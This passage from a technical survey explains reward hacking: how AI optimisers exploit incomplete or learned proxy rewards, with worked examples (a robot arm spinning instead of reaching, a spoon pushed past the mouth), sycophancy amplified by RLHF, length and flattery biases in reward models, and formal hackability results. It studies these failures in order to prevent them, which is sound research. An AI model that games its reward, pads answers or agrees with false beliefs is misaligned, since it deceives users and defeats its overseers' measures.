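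Contracts with gaps usually work anyway, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A seller of peas knows without being told that rotten ones are unacceptable. An optimiser with an incomplete proxy has no such help, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI systems that could fill gaps as people do. They argue that a machine needs this help even though it has no selfish interests and its designer chooses its goal, because a conflict arises as soon as training begins with a reward that differs from what the designer wants. The machine and the designer then each do best by their own measure, possibly at the other's expense.

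Some contracts are incomplete on purpose because the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A designer can similarly plan from the start to revise the reward, and several ways to escape the theorem take this form.

### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang argue that reward hacking is structurally inevitable, and they derive this from axioms they think no alignment researcher should deny. The first four are that the quality of work has several dimensions, that any evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality, that agents respond to evaluation, and that effort is finite. From these they derive that the agent neglects unmeasured qualities and that the designer's resulting loss is limited. A fifth axiom concerns interactions between tools.

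Even this modest result needs more than the axioms. In the model, the designer's objective is a weighted sum of all the qualities. A grader that outputs exactly this sum would satisfy the axiom of finite evaluation, because it gives one number for work with many qualities, but an agent that maximised its score would do what the designer wants. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one end-to-end grader could cover everything, and reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. That is true, but one direction is enough if it matches the designer's objective. The distortion comes from a further assumption, that the score gives no weight to some of the qualities. This is very often true of real graders, but it comes from their particular errors and does not follow from their being finite.

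Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which qualities an agent will overdo. For a quality that the evaluation measures, it is

index = λ × (weight in the score ÷ weight for the designer) + (1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the score. For an unmeasured quality it is just 1 − λ. If human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, for instance, the score will give too much weight to pleasing the user. The index for that quality will be above 1, and Wang and Huang predict that the agent will put too much effort into it.

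This rule can fail because qualities compete for effort. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an agent divides ten units of effort among three equally valuable qualities, each equal to ln(1 + effort). The score gives the first quality ten times the designer's weight, the second 1.5 times and the third none. The index for the second is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the rule predicts that the second quality will get too much effort. But it gets only 1.2 units, compared with 3.3 in the best allocation, because the first quality takes the other 8.8. A designer who used the index should compare its values across qualities and ignore whether each is above 1.

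The model also doesn't support Wang and Huang's claim that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound as agents acquire more tools. If each quality is again ln(1 + effort) and has a weight of 1, a unit of effort never produces more than one unit of value. Ten units of effort therefore produce at most 10 units of value, however many tools there are, so the loss cannot exceed 10. Wang and Huang do suggest a sensible experiment in which the same AI model is given larger and larger sets of tools and measured on qualities that nobody evaluates.

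### Holding the omitted features still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine several ways to escape their theorem. For these results they assume that the utility function is concave and the constraint convex, which roughly means that each extra unit of a feature adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as much of the limited resources.

The simplest escape is an optimiser that leaves every omitted feature unchanged. If the proxy is the true utility function with the omitted features fixed at their starting values, proxy utility and true utility are equal in every state the optimiser can reach, so any gain in one is a gain in the other (Proposition 2). In the content recommendation example, a system that starts at (2, 2, 2, 2) and must keep diversity and well-being at 2 can raise revenue and engagement to 6.8 each. True utility ends at 17.6, compared with 14.1 for a system free to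 reduce diversity and well-being. But a system that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) cannot improve on its starting state, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of budget, and the best use of the remaining 2 is to keep revenue and engagement at 1 each.

This escape requires the system to protect features that the designer could not list. Researchers have tried to get around this by restricting change in general. In 2017, for example, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising an AI for making the world differ from one in which the AI had never existed. But this penalty also falls on changes the designer wants, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly. The designer must also weigh the included features correctly. The restaurant system that Cross and colleagues describe could keep everything else constant and still sacrifice its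 customers' satisfaction to serve more meals.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Another possibility is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the system a proxy, new or old, or switch it off.

This does not help against the worst possible optimiser. Between two inspections, it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, which still counts as improving the proxy. The only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch the system off immediately, which also brings no gain (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only when doing so allows it to increase a feature in the proxy, and never changes any feature more than it has to.

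With an efficient optimiser, a well-chosen proxy is safe for a while. The person should include the features with the highest sensitivity, which yield the most utility per unit of resource, and fix the others at their present values in the utility function. Near the present state, any efficient increase in this proxy then raises true utility (Theorem 3). In the content recommendation example, a feature with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the scarcest features are the most sensitive. When revenue and engagement are each at 1, and diversity and well-being are each at 7, the first two have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the last two 0.07. A unit of resource yields about seven times as much utility when the system moves it from diversity or well-being to revenue or engagement. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right features to include at first, even though optimising them eventually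 does harm.

The guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the present state, because sensitivities change as resources move. The person has to recalculate the sensitivities and issue a new proxy before the system leaves that neighbourhood. If the system moves slowly enough for this, true utility rises in every interval (Proposition 4). The system must also never interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

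The process can stop well short of the best state. Suppose the proxy can hold two features and the system is at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), where true utility is 12.85. Three features tie for the highest sensitivity, so the proxy must omit at least one of them. The system might then raise revenue and engagement at the expense of diversity, which is just as scarce. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees nothing here, although true utility is far below 20 and there is plenty of well-being to spare.

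Combining the two escapes solves this problem. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the system holds all the others constant. True utility then converges to its maximum (Proposition 5). If each step runs until the proxy peaks, the process takes three steps from the state above.

| Step | Features in the proxy | A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
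| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.85 |
| 1 | A and D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | A and B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| 3 | C and D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The general result holds because each step raises true utility, which has an upper limit, so utility must converge. It cannot converge while two features have different sensitivities, since moving resources between them would raise it further. When the utility function is concave and the constraint convex, a state that uses the whole budget and has equal sensitivities is optimal.

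Neth objects that this assumes away the original difficulty. People use proxies because they cannot measure everything they value, but the person in this procedure must know the sensitivity of every feature in every state, which means measuring true utility. The objection is strong because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit how *many* features a proxy can contain at once, but let the person choose any features at all. The designers of a real recommendation system have trouble with one particular feature, community well-being, and the last step in the table requires a proxy that includes it. However, the person does not need exact numbers to choose the features, only a reliable sense of which is scarcest and which is most plentiful. Choosing the proxy's weights is harder unless, as here, utility is a simple sum.

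Neth prefers the cruder strategy of using the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This strategy may never reach the best state, and optimisation may have to stop immediately. It requires only that people can tell whether true utility is rising or falling and that the system lets them switch it off. Even the first requirement is hard to meet when the effects of optimisation are slow to appear or when something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, lowers true utility at the same time.

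### Repairing a proxy with feedback

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turns the idea of revising a proxy into a practical method for reinforcement learning. A judge only has to compare examples of behaviour, and nobody has to list features or estimate sensitivities. The method repeats four steps.

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the designer's proxy.
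2. Collect examples of what this policy does and of what a reference policy does.
3. Ask the judge which example in each pair is better.
4. Train a neural network to produce a correction for each step of behaviour, so that the proxy plus the correction agrees with the judge.

Many corrections could explain the same judgements. The method favours those that leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this rule because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some behaviour, as with the points for circling in the boat race.

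They tested it on four simulated tasks. In one, the policy sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns. A policy that optimises this proxy keeps strict rules even when few people are infected. In another, the policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the method also matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch.

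They also prove that if retraining after a correction produces the same policy as before, that policy has at least as high a true return as the reference policy. A worse policy would have lost to the reference policy in some of the comparisons, and the next correction would have changed it. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, compares every relevant pair of behaviours, and judges them by how far each falls short of the best possible choices. It also assumes that the corrected reward fits all the judge's answers. The experiments instead used noisy judgements based on total true reward.

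The judge in these experiments was a program that drew its answers from the true reward, so its answers always reflected the political damage of a lockdown. Human judges can correct an omission only if they notice its effects in the behaviour they compare, and some features that designers leave out are hard to measure because their effects are hard to see. The repaired reward can also remain an imperfect proxy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on it for longer than during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the pandemic task and in a traffic task, but the true return eventually fell in the insulin task.

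## Learned proxies that rely on nuisance variables

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used comparisons to correct a hand-written proxy. Developers of language models often have no such proxy and learn the whole reward from comparisons. They do not have to list the features that matter, but the function they fit is still a proxy and may depend on nuisance variables.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two behaviours, then

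probability that a judge prefers B to A = exp(r(B)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent when they differ by 1 and 95 percent when they differ by 3. Training adjusts the reward model, a neural network, to maximise the probability that the formula assigns to the judges' actual answers. For a robot, a behaviour is a sequence of states and actions, and its total reward is the sum over the steps. For a language model, a behaviour is a single response to a prompt.

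Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels out anything that affects them all equally, because only differences matter. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from differences in ratings with learning from the ratings themselves. If the designer chooses among finitely many reward functions, using differences removes the error caused by these shared disturbances. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, either method can do better, since responses to the same prompt may be too similar for their differences to reveal the weights. Comparisons do not cancel out things that differ between the responses, such as length.

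Tien and colleagues describe this problem with a causal graph, a diagram that shows which variables affect which others. The causal variables x affect the true reward, which affects the judge's answers. The judge's own noise and bias also affect the answers. The nuisance variables z do not affect the true reward, but they may correlate with x because something else affects both or because of how the designer collected the data. The learner receives x, z and the answers, and fits a reward that can depend on both x and z. In a second version of the graph, the true reward also depends on variables that the learner cannot observe.

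Reward misidentification occurs when a learned reward accurately predicts preference comparisons held out from training, but optimising it gives poor true reward. One cause is reliance on nuisance variables, and another is learning a relationship between a causal variable and the reward that is mistaken but fits the training data.

### How a small error becomes a large loss

Suppose the true reward is x and the learned reward is x + 0.2z. In the training data, z stays within 0.1 of zero, so the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.02. An optimiser then starts from x = 0 and z = 0 in a world where raising z by one unit lowers x by 0.1, and z can reach 1,000. Each unit of z adds 0.2 to the learned reward directly and subtracts 0.1 through x, for a net gain of 0.1. The optimiser therefore raises z to 1,000, which lowers the true reward to −100 and raises the learned reward to −100 +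 200 = 100.

The proxy in this example includes everything that matters, with the right weight. The harm arises because x and z compete, as in Neth's case of a proxy made up of things nobody values. If raising z did not lower x, the optimiser would inflate the learned reward without changing the true reward. If each unit of z lowered x by more than 0.2, the optimiser would not raise z. The true reward falls furthest when the reduction is just below 0.2. At 0.19, it falls to −190 while the learned reward rises by only 10. The training error is a poor guide to these losses because it depends on how far z moved in the training data, while the losses depend on how far the optimiser can move z.

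A designer would hardly notice the error in a held-out test. The nuisance variable can change the difference in learned reward between two behaviours by at most 0.04, so the learned reward can misrank a pair only if their x values differ by less than 0.04. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, fewer than 1 percent of pairs are that close.

The false weight could also arise by chance. Suppose z is spread evenly over its narrow range and unrelated to x, and the judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A designer who fits the two weights to 52,326 comparisons will estimate the weight on z with a standard error of about 0.18, so an estimate of 0.2 would be unremarkable even if the correct value is 0. Halving the standard error would take four times as many comparisons, whereas letting z vary ten times as widely in the training data would reduce it about tenfold with no extra comparisons.

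More data may not help if the learner sees a causal variable only through a noisy measurement. In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), user engagement raises both the length of a response and the quality of its content. The reward model sees the exact length but only a noisy measure of the content. Because length provides extra information about quality, the model gives it weight, and a policy can exploit this by padding its responses. A causal method that first removed the part of the data that length could predict gave length a weight of about zero, the correct value in the simulation.

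### Three robot tasks

Tien and colleagues looked for reward misidentification in simulated robot tasks whose true rewards they knew. The tasks included Reacher, the one in which the arm folded up and spun instead of reaching its target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, mixed in random actions at rates from 0 to 100 percent, and recorded 324 runs. These runs form 52,326 pairs, and a program used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. Another 60 runs supplied the test pairs. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

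| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

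In each of these tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward has a higher learned return than the policy that does the job properly, so the problem isn't that training failed to find a good policy for the learned reward. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, where the true reward is mostly for running forwards, the reward learned from the most data gave the good policy a much higher return. The policy trained on that reward still did badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the policy's training.

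The weight on joint speed in Reacher works like the weight on z in the earlier example. It was small because speed correlated only slightly with true reward in the training data, and the learned reward correctly ranked runs in which the arm reached the target above runs in which it merely folded up. But the arm could spin much faster than it had in those runs, and at such speeds spinning earned more learned reward than reaching the target.

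In Feeding, the main error involved a causal variable. In almost all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where moving it further in the same direction always brings it closer. The learned reward credited this movement instead of closeness to the mouth. It still did so after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

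Removing the nuisance variables from the reward model's inputs greatly improved performance in Reacher, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the spoon's position had to stay in the inputs. Hadfield-Menell's simulated robot learned to ignore irrelevant features, but it kept receiving orders while it acted, whereas these reward models learned only from runs recorded beforehand.

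Noise in the judge's answers made the learned policies worse, often without lowering test accuracy. Tien and colleagues simulated judges who chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, paid less attention to earlier events, skipped pairs of bad runs, or gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. In one Feeding experiment, a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from perfect answers, but further from it on the states that the robots visited while optimising.

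### Causal variables that the learner cannot see

In another version of Feeding, the reward model's inputs included no information about the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the reward model's inputs included all the causal variables. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time, even though its inputs also lacked information about the food. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which needed this information to learn the task.

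Leaving out a causal variable may produce a learned reward that both omits a feature that matters and relies on nuisance variables. In this case, the learned reward cannot depend on the food. It also gave more weight to a joint angle and to two components of the robot's movement that have no effect on the true reward, presumably because they helped to predict what the missing variable would have explained.

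In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even with every causal variable visible, no nuisance variables and perfect answers. A scratch requires contact, a change of position and limited force, and the network did not learn to combine these. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input recording whether a scratch had occurred.

These results come from simulations with small neural networks and three random seeds per condition, not from theorems. They show that a reward model can pass its test and still lead to very bad behaviour, but not how often this happens.

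### Choosing better comparisons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study the same failure in offline learning, where the learner must work from behaviour recorded beforehand. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents went straight to the goal and stopped there, still water predicts success, so the reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

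Their method queries judges about the recordings that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model, and sorts them into a single ranking. Placing a new recording in the ranking also determines how it compares with every other recording. With the same number of questions, the average true return over five seeds rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with a lava barrier. Every method failed on one task, and the evidence that this method beats ordinary preference learning is not strong.

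Ordinary preference learning in the lava world had a standard deviation of 12.8 across seeds, larger than its mean, because some runs learned the real goal and others learned the spurious one. Both rewards fitted the recordings, so which one the network learned depended on chance. Choosing recordings carefully can help only if some of them distinguish the two rewards, for instance by showing an agent that stops in the wrong place.

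### Low error and low regret

The can-collecting robot shows why a small average error does not guarantee a small loss. Its proxy reward is 2 too high for searching on a low battery and correct everywhere else. If this action makes up 1 percent of the training data, the average error is 0.02, and if it makes up 0.1 percent, the error is 0.002. In both cases, the policy that maximises the proxy always searches, and its regret is 13.3.

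Fluri and colleagues (2025) study this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret. The error is averaged over the training distribution, whereas regret depends on the behaviour that optimisation produces. Fluri and colleagues also show that countermeasures applied to the policy instead of the reward can fail.

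The guarantee holds again if the data cover every action the agent can take in every state. Let ε be the average size of the error, and let p be the smallest share of the data for any action in any state.

1. No single error can exceed ε/p, because an error of that size in the rarest case would already account for the whole average.
2. Visit counts add up to 1/(1 − discount factor), so the learned and true returns of any policy differ by at most ε/(p(1 − discount factor)).
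3. The optimiser's policy has at least as high a learned return as the truly best policy. Its regret is therefore at most 2ε/(p(1 − discount factor)), since each of the two returns may be wrong by the amount in step 2.

If the robot's four combinations of state and action appear equally often in its data, an average error of 0.02 limits regret to 1.6. If the rarest combination makes up 1 percent of the data, the limit is 40, which is useless because the returns of two policies can differ by at most 20. So for any fixed dataset that covers every action, regret tends to zero as the error does, but no single level of error is low enough for every dataset.

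No dataset can include every response a language model could give, so theorists ask how well the reference policy covers the responses that matter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. It is the ratio of a response's probability under a good policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the good policy's responses. If the good policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is 10,000.

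They prove that no method of choosing responses can guarantee a regret below

¼ × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error),

where the error is measured on the reference policy's responses and the coefficient is at least 16. With a coefficient of 10,000 and a typical error of 0.01, this is 0.25, on a scale where rewards may run from 0 to 1. For every method, there are a true reward and a reward model within these limits for which the loss is at least that large. A common method, best-of-N, draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Huang and colleagues prove that it deteriorates once N is too large.

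### Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour

Even unlimited comparisons may not be enough if the policy is chosen only to maximise the learned reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The estimated weights then converge on the true ones, but only under a measure that gives less weight to errors in features that vary little in the training comparisons. In the earlier example, an error in the weight on z would barely count. For every number of comparisons above one, Zhu and colleagues give cases where the policy that maximises the estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1.

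A more cautious optimiser can avoid this. Jiang and Xie give the example of choosing between options that have been tried different numbers of times. An option with few trials may look best through luck, so the optimiser should compare the options' lowest plausible values instead of their averages. This is known as pessimism. Unlike an optimiser that trusts its estimates, a pessimistic one doesn't need good data on every policy it might choose, only on the policy it hopes to match.

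Pessimism would have prevented the failure in the example with x and z. The estimated weight on z is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. Subtracting two standard errors gives −0.16 per unit increase in z, so the optimiser would leave z unchanged.

This works only if the designer can measure uncertainty reliably. Tien and colleagues tried a rough version. They trained a second network to tell the original runs from the new policy's behaviour, and subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour from the learned reward. Performance got worse because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too. They also ran 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model, but the policy still did badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues succeeded with a similar loop in other tasks, possibly because they started from a designer's proxy and corrected it in a particular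 direction.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from comparisons of recorded responses. The bound depends on how well the policy that produced those responses covers the target policy, so if a different language model produced them, that model's coverage is what matters. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that reinforcement learning, which draws new responses during training, can work with partial coverage if the learned reward has a fixed upper limit. Developers often impose such a limit by clipping or rescaling rewards.

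*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) proves that pessimism is unnecessary when the data cover every action evenly, but that biased human ratings can limit how good the learned policy is even then. In Tien and colleagues' causal graph, this bias directly affects the ratings, so a reward model that perfectly predicts the ratings also reproduces the bias.

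### Length, style and agreement

Length is one of many nuisance variables in language model outputs. Wang and colleagues explain that people find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. They also report that models scoring reasoning step by step give higher scores to longer steps, even when the logic is the same.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. Longer responses could earn higher rewards because their content is better, so the researchers used a language model to rewrite each response with more of one feature and otherwise the same content. They then rewrote the result without the feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and a majority vote decided each pair.

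The reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority on about 40 percent of the pairs. On average, people mildly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). The training data partly explain this. When only one of two responses used a list, labellers chose it 65.5 percent of the time. They favoured jargon only slightly, at 54.4 percent, yet the reward models disagreed with people about jargon on more than half of the rewritten pairs.

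To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing response had been given more of one feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for length. Disagreement about lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, and about flattery from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The method probably overcorrects because the added feature is always in the losing response, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant.

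Other methods try to separate the causes of quality from its correlates inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the model's internal representation of a response into causal and non-causal parts, which made its scores much less sensitive to length and flattering phrases. In its mathematical tests, the ordinary reward models strongly favoured shorter responses, so length bias can go in either direction. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tested its models on rewritten responses and found their scores insensitive to length but more sensitive to whether a response stayed on topic.

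### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward learned from people's preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimising that reward increases sycophancy. They assume an ideal optimiser that maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This optimiser multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where a larger β means more optimisation pressure.

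Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) ÷ average of exp(β × reward),

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's responses. Under weak optimisation pressure, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20 percent of the time and agreeing always earns 1 extra point. The rate rises to 40 percent at β = 1 and 83 percent at β = 3. A reference policy that never agrees would not start to, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

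Shapira and colleagues trace the extra reward for agreement to the people who compare responses. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this extra reward depends on the average log-odds that a judge prefers an agreeing response to a correcting one. Judges can therefore favour agreement in most pairs without producing a reward for it. For example, if they prefer the agreeing response 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are negative. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the prompt's mistaken belief.

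To see how common such rewards are, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling chose agreeing responses more often on these questions and less often on the others. An average over all questions would therefore hide that the same reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing it on others.

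Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents optimisation from increasing agreement. It penalises agreeing responses whenever the user's belief is false. In the example above, the penalty equals the 1 extra point. The correction is theoretical and requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. They warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

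### Fixing one feature at a time

Suppose that a learned reward is x + 0.2z + 0.15w, where x is the true reward and z and w are nuisance variables. Raising either nuisance variable by one unit lowers x by 0.1, and their total cannot exceed 1,000. An optimiser will raise z to 1,000, and the true reward will fall from 0 to −100. If the designer then removes z from the learned reward, the optimiser will raise w to 1,000 instead, and the true reward will again be −100.

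Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and report an example from a small language model that they trained on a learned reward with a penalty for length. As the penalty increased, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. The penalty caused both changes, since neither occurred in training without it. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not change.

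It is less clear how the length penalty caused these effects. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it redirects optimisation towards confidence, because shorter answers contain fewer qualifications and reward models favour confident answers. But a length penalty also penalises useful words, so some of the lost accuracy may simply result from the answers being shorter.

They also tested two published corrections on five reward models. One, meant to remove the effect of length, reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a set of responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average across prompts hid a length bias among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy chooses between. Among those, all four of the strongest reward models now favoured shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

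Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always detect such failures, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each response. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy, which affects what the optimised policy will do but not the scores on the fixed responses. Every such score is therefore identical across the four cases. Optimising the corrected reward raises the true reward in two of them, although in one of these it also changes another nuisance feature. The correction fails to help in the other two, either because optimisation shifts to another feature or because the correction removed something useful.

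An evaluator can tell the four cases apart by optimising one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then measuring the true reward and the other nuisance features in both policies' responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reports all of this evidence. Even a full test covers only the nuisance features the evaluator thought to measure, and it requires an independent measure of the true reward.

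## When a proxy reverses the true preference: hackability in any Markov decision process

The results so far depend on how the proxy goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires the proxy to omit a feature, and the reward models in the robot experiments relied on nuisance variables or misrepresented causal ones. Skalse and colleagues prove a result that assumes nothing about the error. If two rewards differ at all in how they rank the policies of a finite Markov decision process, and neither gives every policy the same return, then there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

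### The definition

An environment is everything in a Markov decision process except the reward. For a fixed environment and policy set Π, J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the returns of policy π under the reward functions R₁ and R₂, respectively.

**Definition 1.** R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to Π and the environment if there are policies π and π′ in Π such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable.

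Both inequalities are strict, so it does not count as a reversal if one reward prefers one policy to another and the other reward ranks them equal. Two kinds of pair are therefore unhackable. In the first, at least one reward is trivial on Π, meaning that it gives every policy in Π the same return and so has no strict preferences to reverse. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent on Π, meaning that they rank every pair of policies in Π identically. Neither kind is much use to a designer, because an agent can learn nothing from a trivial proxy, and a designer who could write an equivalent one would hardly need a proxy. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

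Hackability is symmetric, so it makes no difference which reward is the proxy. If π and π′ show that R₁ and R₂ are hackable, the same two policies in the other order show that R₂ and R₁ are. Unhackability is not transitive. A reward of zero for everything is unhackable with both the can-collecting robot's true reward and the negative of that reward, but those two disagree about every strict preference. A designer therefore cannot show that a proxy is safe by comparing both it and the true reward with a third reward.

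The definition covers every pair of policies in the set, however unlikely training is to produce them, because training can have surprising results. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 example in which Zhang and colleagues found better training settings for the simulated runner HalfCheetah, and it learned to cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulator. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, no such surprise can raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

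### Three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function gives each room a value, listed in that order, and the robot's return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The designer might overlook the kitchen, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0], or both the bedroom and the kitchen, which gives [1, 0, 0].

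| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable over these eight policies because whenever it scores one policy above another, the first policy's true reward is at least as high as the second's. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms combined.

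A designer might also ignore the differences in value between rooms. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

When a proxy has the right numbers for the rooms it includes, it is unhackable exactly when the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser rule of thumb, that omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. A proxy can satisfy this rule and still be hackable. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.7 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits only the kitchen,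 which is worth less than either of the other rooms. The proxy scores the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen (1), although the true reward of the attic and kitchen is higher, at 1.7. The possible proxy scores are 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so the smallest gap is 0.5, which is less than the kitchen's 0.7.

### Adding chance

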